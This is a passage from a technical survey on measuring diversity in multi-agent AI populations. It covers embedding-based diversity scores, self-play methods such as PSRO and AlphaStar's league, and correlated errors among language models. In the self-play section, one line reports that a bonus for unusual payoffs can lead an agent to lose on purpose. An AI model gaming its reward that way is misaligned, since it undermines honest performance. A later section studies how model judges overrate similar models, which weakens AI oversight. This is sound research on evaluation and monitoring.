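The score describes how different a typical pair of agents is, so it cannot distinguish a team of two specialists from a team of eight. When each robot had its own goal, increasing the team from two to eight barely changed the score (1.51 and 1.43). When the robots had only two goals between them, the same increase lowered the score from 1.49 to 0.81, because more of the pairs were near-duplicates. Hierarchic social entropy, an older robotics measure that groups agents into clusters, rose from 1.51 to 5.21 as the number of robots with separate goals increased from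 two to eight. Researchers need a measure of this sort to find out how many kinds of behaviour a team has.

In another task, two identical robots joined by an unevenly loaded bar had to pass through a gap. A pair with separate policies scored much higher for diversity than a pair with one shared policy, but earned the same reward. When Bettini and colleagues added noise to the robots' observations after training, the pair with separate policies coped better. This is some evidence that measuring behavioural diversity can reveal robustness that reward doesn't show. But it comes from one task, and training separate policies may have helped for reasons other than diversity.

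### What distorts the scores

Embedding measures count some paraphrases as variety, because two wordings of one idea rarely have identical embeddings. They can also miss real disagreement, and this error matters more for independent checks. For example, "the clause is valid" and "the clause is not valid" may have very similar embeddings although they are opposite verdicts. Answer entropy captures this difference if the labels record the verdict.

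The choice of embedding model can change both a population's diversity score and its rank among other populations. Chen and colleagues obtained a Vendi Score of 8.1 with one embedding model and 5.8 with another for the most varied of their five arrangements. The second model also reversed the order of two other arrangements, though it gave them nearly equal scores. An embedding model that captures style will not measure the variety of ideas.

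A diversity score averaged over all observations gives little weight to rare situations. If the two delivery robots meet an obstacle in only one observation out of a hundred, their score falls from 0.25 to 0.005, although they differ near obstacles as much as before. Those may be the only observations in which the difference matters. Expected action variation has the same weakness, as does any text measure averaged over many prompts. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the critical situations in advance and reporting their scores separately.

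Random noise can also look like diversity. If two identical agents each turn left half the time, estimating each policy from ten sampled actions gives an average apparent distance of 0.18 between them. With a hundred actions each, the average is still 0.06. Bettini and colleagues avoid this error by calculating distances from the distributions themselves. But both measures still count the difference between a competent policy and one that acts at random because it has learned nothing. Nonsense is the equivalent in text, and *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) argues that a sound measure should give no credit for shuffled word order or meaningless words.

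Sample size affects some measures more than others. If every pair of texts has a similarity of 0.8, the Vendi Score is 1.62 for three texts, 2.38 for ten and 3.52 for fifty, so Vendi Scores are comparable only between sets of the same size. The distance from the group's average also rises with the number of texts. The mean pairwise distance stays at 0.2, although an estimate from few texts is less precise. Friedman and Dieng cite a proof that, with n samples, the error in estimating the entropy behind the Vendi Score shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many samples.

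### Tests against known differences and human judgement

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures of diversity in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They divided diversity into three parts: variety (how many categories a set contains), balance (how evenly items spread across them) and disparity (how different the categories are). For each part, they built sequences of five datasets in which only that part increased, then checked whether each measure put the datasets in the right order. They ran one version of the test on simulated points and the other on sentences from Wikipedia.

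Six measures did well on all three parts with simulated points, but none met the same standard with real sentences. Mean pairwise distance, the most common choice in earlier research, did about half as well on sentences as on simulated points. Graph Entropy, which turns the embeddings into a network and summarises its structure, was the best measure overall. Its average rank correlation with the true order on sentences was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi Score.

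Su and colleagues advise against using the mean pairwise distance, but every dataset they tested contained 10,000 sentences, so their advice is less certain for small groups of agents. The ranking of measures also depended on the embedding model. The mean pairwise distance captured variety and balance poorly with the main model but reasonably well with another. For a group of ten agents, it is useful alongside a Vendi Score because it is stable across sample sizes.

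A measure can order artificial datasets correctly and still not match what people mean by diversity. Chen and colleagues tested this match for groups of agents by asking five doctoral students in AI which of two sets of research proposals contained more diverse ideas. Each student judged 100 pairs without knowing which system had produced them. The Vendi Score agreed with the majority's choice in 87% of cases, the distance from the group's average in 82%, and the mean pairwise distance in 81%, compared with 50% expected from guessing. If all five students judged the same pairs, the Vendi Score agreed with the majority on six more pairs than the mean pairwise distance did, which is too few to establish that it is better. All the proposals had to be coherent and on topic, so the test does not show how the measures behave when quality varies.

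Evidence from language models outside agent groups is more mixed. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) compared automatic measures with people's majority judgements of diversity on particular tasks. Eight correlations between embedding diversity and those judgements ranged from 0.43 to 0.82. The correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.70 for vocabulary and from 0.06 to 0.73 for a compression-based measure. Embedding diversity was the most reliable of the three, but a measure that works on one task may work poorly on another.

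Embeddings also did well in *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), which used McDiv, an existing test with human-based labels of high and low diversity. On one part of the test, a sentence-embedding measure had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the labels. The study's own measure, which uses a language model to estimate how surprising each text is after the earlier ones, reached 0.73 and did less well on some other parts. In one of them, the low-diversity sets were paraphrases of dramatic story endings, which the model scored as more surprising than the varied endings.

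Some researchers instead ask a language model to judge diversity. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports a test of this on 18 prompts and describes the results as highly correlated with human judgements, but the 18 pairs of scores in its table have a correlation of only about 0.41. Human and model scores both tended to favour the same training method, so the model was a better guide to which method won overall than to the results on individual prompts.

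When people rate the diversity of a set of texts, the quality of the texts seems to affect their ratings. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated sets of five stories from 1 to 5. One training method's stories had an average quality of only 1.8, and people rated their diversity lower, relative to the other methods, than the automatic measure did. The study suggests that readers hesitate to call a set diverse when its stories are bad. High agreement between an automatic measure and human ratings is therefore most informative when the texts are of similar quality.

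### Measuring a population

The first decision is whether to count an answer, a full run, an agent's policy or a group's joint output as one item. Mixing these units can produce a misleading figure. Chen and colleagues divided the Vendi Score of 50 proposals by the number of agents in each discussion group, and the ratio fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven. The Vendi Score itself rose slightly, from about 3.1 to 3.3, so the ratio fell only because the divisor was larger.

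The unit of comparison should also match the purpose. For a panel that checks contracts, the verdict on each known fault is more useful than the full text of the review, and for a group that proposes products, the idea matters more than its description.

All agents should receive the same tasks, or the same pool of observations if they are trained policies. The researcher should also keep the number of outputs, the output format and the embedding model the same throughout. Chen and colleagues required every proposal to have a title, background, hypothesis and method, so that differences in layout would not be mistaken for differences in ideas. To measure the effect of role instructions, the researcher should vary the roles while keeping the task the same.

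A diversity score for ten agents is easier to interpret when compared with the score for one agent sampled ten times on the same task. If the ten agents have a Vendi Score of 2.6 and the single agent has 2.5, the agents' different roles or models have added little diversity beyond what resampling provides. Repeating both measurements shows how much the scores vary by chance. Each agent should ideally serve as the baseline in turn, since some models produce more repetitive outputs than others. For trained policies, researchers can estimate how much apparent diversity comes from sampling alone by splitting one agent's sampled actions into two halves and measuring the distance between them.

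Finally, a report should give quality alongside diversity, as Friedman and Dieng recommend for the Vendi Score, because poor outputs can raise a diversity score. Off-topic poems, for example, may have raised the Tulu 3 base model's score. One approach is to set a minimum standard, report how many outputs meet it, and measure diversity only among those. The samples compared should still be the same size. If one population has ten acceptable outputs and another has six, a fair comparison uses six from each and averages the first population's score over repeated random draws of six.

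## Strategic diversity in self-play

Two agents can choose different actions in most situations and still lose to the same opponent. Measures of strategic diversity therefore compare agents by their results against a range of opponents. These measures matter most in self-play, where agents play only against each other and get less varied practice if their strategies become alike.

### Cycles and dead ends

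In rock, paper, scissors, the standard example, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss. A best response to an opponent's strategy is one that scores as much as possible against it, so paper is the best response to rock. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. In this game's only equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time.

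In a symmetric zero-sum game like rock-paper-scissors, a strategy's exploitability is the payoff a best response earns against it. It is 1 for a player who always plays rock, 0.5 for one who mixes rock and paper evenly, and 0 for the equilibrium mixture.

Suppose an agent starts with rock and trains only against its latest version. It learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. Every version beats the one before it, so training appears to be going well, but exploitability stays at 1.

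This kind of self-play works reliably only if an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier versions. That is true in a transitive game, where each agent has a strength rating and the higher rating wins. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proves that every game of the type it studies is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins against some opponents cancel its losses against others. Self-play has produced very strong players of chess and Go, which are fairly close to transitive. Cycles are more common in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, such as poker.

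Self-play can also settle on one strategy. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how this could happen in a video game where players build and command armies in real time. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will at first use aircraft badly and do worse with them, so it is unlikely to discover how to use them well. If its opponents are copies that also avoid aircraft, it gets no practice defending against air attacks.

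In cooperative games, agents can settle on a convention that fails with unfamiliar partners. *PopGen* (2026) tested this in a task where agents must meet at one of four landmarks. Each of five populations contained four self-play policies started from different random seeds. Every policy committed to a single landmark, and the populations covered an average of 2.8 landmarks each. In one population, all four policies chose the same landmark.

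The average is weaker evidence of collapse than it seems, because four policies choosing independently at random would cover 2.7 landmarks on average. The problem is more probably that nothing in the training keeps the policies different from one another. Adding earlier checkpoints from the same runs did not help, because they followed the same conventions with less skill.

### Policy-space response oracles

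One way to avoid cycles is to keep every agent and train new ones against a mixture of the old. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a general algorithm called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a good response to given opponents, usually reinforcement learning. With two players, the algorithm works as follows:

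1. Give each player a population of one policy, such as one that acts at random, and play games to estimate the payoffs.
2. Treat the choice of a policy as a move in a smaller game, called the meta-game. Use the payoff table to compute a meta-strategy for each player, which assigns a probability to every policy in that player's population.
3. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn from the other player's meta-strategy. These opponents do not learn during this step.
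4. Add the new policies to the populations, play games to fill in the missing payoffs, and return to step 2.

The meta-strategy determines what the algorithm does. If it puts all the probability on the latest policy, the result is the cycling procedure described above. Giving all past policies equal probability produces fictitious play, a method from the 1950s whose average strategy converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Using a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game as the meta-strategy produces the double oracle algorithm.

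If this last version is applied to rock, paper, scissors with rock as the first policy, the best response is paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of the meta-game puts all its weight on paper, and the next response is scissors. Once the population contains all three moves, the equilibrium gives each a weight of one third. No response earns more than 0 against that mixture, so the search ends. The agents learn the moves in the same order as in the cycle, but the earlier moves stay in the population.

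The algorithm had to find every strategy in the game before it could stop. This would be infeasible in a large game, although Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that equilibria often need only a small share of the available strategies. The payoff table also grows quickly, since it has Kⁿ entries for n players with K policies each. With 100 policies each, two players need 10,000 entries and three need a million.

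A policy trained only against an equilibrium may do badly against opponents that are not part of that equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy at least a small chance of being chosen as an opponent.

### Two measures based on payoffs

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a measure that ignores differences between agents when those differences do not affect results. It should also give no credit to agents that merely find new ways to lose. Let A(i, j) be the payoff of agent i against agent j, and let p be a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game, choosing the most evenly spread one if there are several. Effective diversity is

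d = sum over all i and j of p(i) × p(j) × max(A(i, j), 0).

The quantity d measures how much the agents in the equilibrium beat one another. With rock alone, every game is a tie, so d is 0. With rock and paper, the equilibrium uses only paper, so every game is still a tie and d is still 0. With all three moves, each has probability 1/3 and there are three winning pairings, so d = 3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/3.

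Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, instead use a determinantal point process, a way of drawing random subsets that makes similar items unlikely to appear together. Each agent has a row in the payoff matrix M that lists its results against every agent in the population. The matrix L = MMᵀ compares these rows. The probability of drawing a particular subset is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that belongs to its members, and the empty subset has a determinant of 1. The diversity score is the expected number of agents in the draw, or expected cardinality:

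expected cardinality = sum of λ/(1 + λ),

where the λ are the eigenvalues of L.

For rock alone, L is 0, so the draw is always empty and the score is 0. For rock and paper, L has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The four subsets (neither, rock, paper, both) all have a determinant of 1, so they are equally likely and the expected number of agents drawn is 1. For all three moves, the eigenvalues are 3, 3 and 0, and the score is 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5.

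The table adds a second copy of rock as a test. The last column shows how much the population loses to a best response when it plays its least exploitable mixture.

| Population | Effective diversity | Expected cardinality | Loss to a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rock, paper | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Two rocks, paper, scissors | 1/3 | 1.67 | 0 |

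Effective diversity is no higher for a population of rock and paper than for paper alone, because paper beats rock. Yet adding rock reduces the population's worst-case loss. Paper alone loses 1 to scissors, while a mixture of two-thirds paper and one-third rock loses at most 1/3 on average against any strategy.

Expected cardinality has the opposite fault, since it rises when a population gains a second rock, which adds no diversity. A draw never contains both copies, but the extra copy creates more subsets that include a rock. It also adds an opponent, which lengthens the payoff rows of paper and scissors. The inflation is limited, as even a hundred rocks with one paper and one scissors would score 1.99. Perez Nieves and colleagues point out that their measure remains well defined when a population contains duplicates, but duplicates can still change the score.

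These figures use the raw payoffs, as the paper's definition does. Perez Nieves and colleagues also discuss a normalised version in which every row of payoffs has length 1. In that version, the three moves score 1.2, and adding a second rock raises the score to about 1.3. Rock alone has no normalised score, because a row of zeros cannot be scaled to length 1.

Without normalisation, both measures depend on the size of the payoffs, so comparisons need a common payoff scale. If a win is worth 10 points instead of 1, the three moves have an expected cardinality of 1.99 and an effective diversity of 3.33, even though play does not change. Balduzzi and colleagues also allow payoffs that equal the probability of winning minus one half, which would give the three moves an effective diversity of 1/6.

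### Diverse populations that are easy to exploit

Perez Nieves and colleagues discuss a variant of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, X, which earns 0.4 against each of the other three. A population of rock, paper and scissors still has an effective diversity of 1/3 and an expected cardinality of 1.5, but every mixture of the three loses 0.4 to X. A population of X alone scores 0 on both measures, though no opponent can exploit it. Adding X to the other three lowers effective diversity to 0, because the equilibrium now uses only X, but raises expected cardinality to 2.15. A training bonus for expected cardinality would therefore at least reward the discovery of X.

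The variant also shows a weakness in the training method that Balduzzi and colleagues built on effective diversity. Their method trains each agent in the equilibrium only against the agents that it beats or ties with. They reasoned that training rock against paper would make rock more like scissors, so agents that worked on their weaknesses would lose their distinct strengths. But in the four-move game, rock trains against a mixture of rock and scissors. Rock scores 0.5 on average against that mixture and X scores 0.4, so the search never finds X. Ordinary PSRO would find X, because it is the best response to an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors.

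The experimental evidence on this method is mixed. Balduzzi and colleagues tested it on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide ten coins among three areas and the higher bid wins each area, and on a related continuous game. It beat self-play and two standard versions of PSRO in both. But the main comparison was unfair to self-play, because it counted only self-play's final agent. When all the agents from self-play were kept, self-play slightly outperformed the two standard versions in Blotto, so much of its apparent weakness there came from discarding old agents. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports later tests on the card game Goofspiel, in which ordinary PSRO beat the method in 61% of games.

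Both measures, and several others, were designed to enlarge a population's gamescape, which is the range of payoffs it can obtain against a given set of opponents by mixing its policies. Yao and colleagues prove that a larger gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for a less exploitable population. They include *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) in this criticism, although it combines payoffs with differences in behaviour.

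The four-move game illustrates both halves of the theorem. If the only opponent so far plays rock, then rock earns 0, paper earns 1, and mixtures of the two can earn anything in between. X earns 0.4. A population of rock and paper therefore has a larger gamescape than X alone, yet it is more exploitable. Adding X to rock and paper leaves the gamescape unchanged, because a mixture of the two could already earn 0.4, but it gives the population a strategy that nobody can exploit. Yao and colleagues add that a bonus for unusual payoffs can encourage an agent to lose on purpose.

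They propose measuring a population by its policy hull, the set of all strategies that it can play by mixing its policies. Their version of PSRO trains each new policy to maximise

payoff against the opponent's meta-strategy + λ × distance from the nearest strategy in the hull,

where λ sets the weight of the diversity bonus. The distance compares action probabilities in the situations that arise during play, like the behavioural measures described earlier, and does not use payoffs. A second rock earns no bonus, because its distance from the hull is 0. X does earn a bonus when the population contains only rock and paper, even though its payoff against rock was within their reach.

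If one population's hull contains another's, the first population is no more exploitable than the second. This guarantee is useful but limited. Adding any policy to a population, for whatever reason, never makes it more exploitable. A larger hull can also leave exploitability unchanged. For example, adding scissors to rock and paper in the four-move game enlarges the hull, but the population still loses 0.4 to X. The guarantee also does not apply when neither population's hull contains the other's. The measure's practical value therefore depends on whether the bonus leads training to useful policies sooner.

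Tests by Yao and colleagues suggest that it does. One test used a payoff table for 888 StarCraft policies, on which Perez Nieves and colleagues had already reached low exploitability with fewer than 50 policies. The new method did better on that table than all the other methods, including expected cardinality. It also had the lowest exploitability in a simplified form of poker. In Goofspiel, it won 58% of games against ordinary PSRO, 64% against the method of Balduzzi and colleagues, and 63% against a version of PSRO that trains several responses in parallel. But Yao and colleagues left expected cardinality, which they regarded as unable to scale to reinforcement learning, out of the tests on the two card games. The evidence that the new method outperforms it therefore comes only from simpler games in which each player makes a single choice.

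### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar (Vinyals et al., 2019) is the best-known use of a varied population in self-play. It ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human StarCraft II players. Its training was designed to find the agents' weaknesses, unlike the method of Balduzzi and colleagues.

The training population, called the league, had twelve learning agents. As they trained, the system regularly saved frozen copies of them as further opponents, and almost 900 of these players accumulated over 44 days. The learning agents had three roles:

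- **Main agents**, one for each of the game's three races, were the players that DeepMind wanted to improve. They played 35% of their games against the latest main agents and 50% against past players from the whole league. The remaining 15% were against old main agents that they could no longer beat and exploiters from earlier in training.
- **Main exploiters**, also one per race, looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. After an exploiter had beaten all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or had run out of time, the system saved a copy and reset the exploiter to its starting point.
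- **League exploiters**, two per race, looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. Each time the system saved a copy of one, there was a 25% chance that it also reset the agent.

An exploiter was meant to expose a flaw so that the main agents could train against it, and did not need to be a good all-round player.

The system also chose past opponents by difficulty. If w is the agent's win rate against an opponent, the probability of facing that opponent is proportional to (1 − w) raised to a chosen power. With a power of 1, an opponent that the agent beats half the time appears five times as often as one that it beats 90% of the time, and an opponent that it always beats never appears. The agent therefore faces a rare but effective counter-strategy more often than it would if it played every opponent equally often.

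Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this design in a smaller experiment with one map and one race. The table compares ways of choosing opponents without any exploiters. The last column measures forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
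| Past versions, the hardest most often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

An agent trained only against its latest version reached almost the highest rating, but some earlier version could typically beat it more often than not. A rating averages over opponents, so it can hide this kind of forgetting. Mixing past versions into the training opponents removed most of the forgetting without lowering the rating.

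Adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. On the usual Elo scale, the total gain of 284 points means winning about 84% of games against the original agent. A measure of how well the whole league performed against other leagues rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. A league with exploiters also contains more agents, so some of the improvement may have come from having more opponents.

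Human games were another important source of variety. Every agent first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games. Without any human data, an agent's rating was 149, compared with 1,020 when reinforcement learning started from the imitating agent. A penalty for moving too far from human play raised the rating to 1,400, and rewards for following build orders sampled from human games raised it to 1,540. AlphaStar's success is therefore only partly evidence for leagues, because its agents did not have to discover the wide range of strategies they began with.

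AlphaStar's results against people do not show how exploitable it was either. Its opponents did not know they were facing it, and Vinyals and colleagues note that the matches did not directly measure how well it would withstand repeated attempts to exploit it.

### Self-play with language models

Recent research on self-play in language models has focused on whether self-play improves reasoning and play. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained models on two-player zero-sum language games against copies of themselves. The models kept improving, while training against fixed opponents failed. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) compared several kinds of opponent and also found self-play the most effective. The resulting agent won 54.76% of its games against GPT-4, a model from 2023.

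Neither comparison shows whether a growing population of opponents would work better. An agent learns little from a fixed opponent once it can win easily, whereas a league keeps adding new opponents. Like AlphaStar's Elo rating, a win rate against GPT-4 is also a poor test of strategic diversity, because an agent could win most of these games and still lose consistently to an earlier version of itself.

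More direct evidence that self-play reduces the randomness of a model's output comes from *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), which studied AZR, a method in which one model both proposes problems and solves them. The entropy of the model's token choices fell during training, at a rate that depended on the model's size and the set-up. It fell less when the proposer was frozen and only the solver learned. The study suggests that training both roles doubles the pressure on the model's output distribution.

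A drop in token entropy is a loss of variety in wording or reasoning steps, and it may or may not involve a loss of strategies. A model that explains its choice in many different ways but always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors has high token entropy and an exploitability of 1. Lower entropy makes a model less likely to try something new, so it could lead to strategic collapse. However, AZR's proposer and solver do not play a game in which strategies can be compared by their payoffs.

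Researchers have begun to combine language models with the older population methods. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), language models generate the response policies. Researchers do not yet know whether populations help language-model agents as much as they helped AlphaStar. A convincing test would be to train one agent by plain self-play and another against a league, using the same amount of computation for each, then train a new exploiter against each finished agent and compare how often the exploiters win.

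## Measuring whether models make the same mistakes

Win rates show whether agents in a game share a weakness. When a task has right answers, as contract review does, researchers can instead give several models the same questions and compare their errors.

Raw agreement is a poor measure of whether models make the same mistakes, because it rises as models become more accurate, even if their errors are independent. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions, compared with only 25% if each is right half the time.

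### Three measures of shared error

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. With four options and wrong answers that are equally likely to be chosen, independent models would match on a third of these questions.

Another measure is the correlation between error vectors. Each model gets a list with a 1 for every wrong answer and a 0 for every right one. If the two models' error rates are e and f, and both are wrong on a share b of the questions, the correlation between their lists is

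(b − ef) / √(e(1 − e) × f(1 − f)).

The correlation between two models' errors is the r in the formula for the effective number of agents. It does not depend on which wrong answer each model gives, and it cannot reach 1 when the error rates differ. If one model errs on 10% of questions and the other on 40%, the highest possible correlation is 0.41, even if the second model fails on every question the first gets wrong.

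Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both kinds of information in a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It starts from observed agreement, the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Let p and q be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and let k be the number of options. The agreement expected from independent models is

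expected = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) × average of 1/(k − 1),

and the score is

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and the maximum is 1. Comparing probabilities instead of top answers prevents small differences from looking large. Two models that split their probability 49 to 51 and 51 to 49 between two options have different top answers but behave almost identically.

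The table compares four pairs of models on 100 questions with four options each. Every model is right on 90 questions and puts all its probability on one option. The first row shows the average for independent models.

| Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Raw agreement | Agreement when both err | Error correlation | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 81% | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 82% | 100% | 0 | 0.04 |
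| 5 | 4 | 89% | 80% | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0 | 90% | 0% | 1 | 0.46 |

When both models in the second pair err, they always give the same wrong answer, but they err together no more often than chance predicts. The models in the last pair always fail together but never give the same wrong answer. If agents only approve or reject a contract, all that matters is how often they err together. With several possible answers, it helps if the agents' wrong answers differ, because the correct answer can then win with fewer votes.

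### Shared errors on two leaderboards

Kim and colleagues applied their measure to existing results from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard included 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM included 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions with four options.

When two models on Hugging Face both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On HELM, the average was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance would predict.

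Some pairs of models gave the same wrong answer far more often than average. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on roughly 3,100 of the HELM questions (about 22%), and they gave the same wrong answer to all but about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

More accurate models agreed more on their errors. For HELM, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts 74% agreement between two models from different companies if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 52% if each is one standard deviation less accurate. For Hugging Face models that differ in both developer and architecture, the figures are 45% and 39%. A shared developer added about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and a shared architecture about 8, so common origins mattered more than accuracy there. Many of the Hugging Face models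 are modified versions of a few base models, so the 349 entries represent far fewer separate development efforts.

The chance levels are probably too low, because they assume that models choose all wrong options equally often. If one of three wrong options accounts for 75% of errors and the others for 12.5% each, two independent models that both err will agree 59% of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and ignores differences in question difficulty.

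Mistakes in the answer key could also make accurate models appear to share errors. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of the questions on a four-option test. If two independent models actually answer 70% of questions correctly, they will give the same answer on about 40% of the questions where both are marked wrong. At 90% true accuracy, this rises to about 73%, because most of the matching answers marked wrong are in fact correct.

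Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, found a problem of this kind in a set of 529 questions asking for rough numerical estimates. On 144 of them, the reference answer was more than a thousand times larger or smaller than the models' median estimate. Leaving these out lowered the average correlation between different models' errors from 0.63 to 0.41. The 0.41 may be too low, since the filter would also remove questions on which the models really did share a large error.

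### Similar models as judges and teachers

Developers often use one language model to grade another. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using a judge model's own answers as the answer key. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, and often inflated scores most for models from the judge's own company. Judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

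A judge that grades another model against its own answers can overrate it only if they share errors. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of four-option questions and the model on 60%. If they err independently, their answers match on about 51% of questions, so the judge underrates the model by about 9 points. If the model instead fails on every question that the judge gets wrong, and gives the judge's wrong answer on 60% of them, their answers match on 72% and the judge overrates the model by 12 points.

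Goel and colleagues tested a more realistic form of judging, in which nine judge models without an answer key marked 39 other models' written answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong. They measured similarity on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's as correct, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

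Across all nine judges, the average correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it was 0.84. Accuracy explained much of this, since better models deserved higher scores and were also more similar to the judges. After controlling for multiple-choice accuracy, the correlation was 0.60 to 0.65 for the smaller judges and 0.35 to 0.45 for those with at least 32 billion parameters. This control may have been incomplete, because multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect substitute for the accuracy of written answers. A judge may also give similar models higher scores because it shares their misconceptions, rather than because of their style.

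Similarity also matters when one model trains another. In weak-to-strong training, a larger model learns from a smaller one's labels and can become more accurate than its teacher. Goel and colleagues tried this with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, while the teachers averaged 79.2%. A teacher that makes different mistakes can supply knowledge that the student lacks, and students improved more on tasks where they initially resembled their teachers less. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between student and teacher.

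These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues note that to prove a causal effect, researchers would need a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

A separate analysis divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Average CAPA rose with accuracy on two sets of questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Models built on Mamba, an unusual architecture, did not appear different enough to avoid the trend.

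Both studies cover models from 2024 or earlier, and the newest in Kim and colleagues' HELM data is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their results do not establish that errors have continued to converge since then. Newer measurements, such as Kohli's study of nine judges, still show correlated errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič found an average correlation of 0.54 among five models from different developers, each with seven or eight billion parameters. The average was 0.37 for another group of five, selected for its accuracy when voting. The members of that group had accuracies from 32% to 85% when working alone, and such unequal error rates limit how high the correlation can be. None of the models they tested had more than 20 billion parameters.

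### Independent samples with correlated errors

Software samples each copy of a model separately, so one copy's random draws don't affect another's. Yet copies of the same model usually have highly correlated errors. An example with two questions shows how both can be true.

Suppose a model answers question A correctly 90% of the time and question B 30% of the time, and two copies of it make errors independently on each question. Both copies are wrong 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time on A and 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time on B, an average of 25%. Each copy is wrong 40% of the time over the two questions together, so if their errors were independent overall, both would be wrong only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. The correlation between their errors is (0.25 − 0.16)/(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.375.

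The correlation arises because learning that one copy was wrong makes it more likely that the question was B. In general, if p is the model's probability of answering a particular question correctly and m is the average of p over all questions, the correlation between copies is

r = variance of p across questions / (m(1 − m)).

The measure ranges from 0, when every question is equally hard for the model, to 1, when the model gets some questions right every time and the rest wrong every time.

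A vote among copies of a model amplifies the answer the model usually gives. A majority of nine copies is almost always right on A but only about 10% of the time on B. The vote's average accuracy is 55%, compared with 60% for a single copy.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this account with 13 models on five sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. The correlation between copies of the same model, averaged over the five sets, ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, which made thirty copies equivalent to between 1.53 and 1.07 independent agents. Increasing the number of copies from 2 to 30 raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the questions. A calculation that treated the copies' answers to each question as independent predicted the vote's accuracy to within half a percentage point on average.

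Most of the models had to give their answer before explaining it. The two that reasoned first had a lower average correlation (0.66, compared with 0.81 for the rest) and gained 7.2 and 2.8 points when the number of copies rose from one to thirty. Voting may therefore help more when models can try different lines of reasoning.

### The dispute over null models

The two-question example also applies to two models that share no data, code or developer. If each has a 90% chance on A and a 30% chance on B, their errors still have a correlation of 0.375. Whether this counts as excess agreement depends on the null model, which is the pattern of agreement the analyst expects from independent models.

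Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that earlier studies used too simple a null model. Kim and colleagues, and Goel and colleagues, allowed for accuracy but treated all questions as interchangeable. Jo and colleagues added difficulty using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its basic form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

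Φ(a × ability + d),

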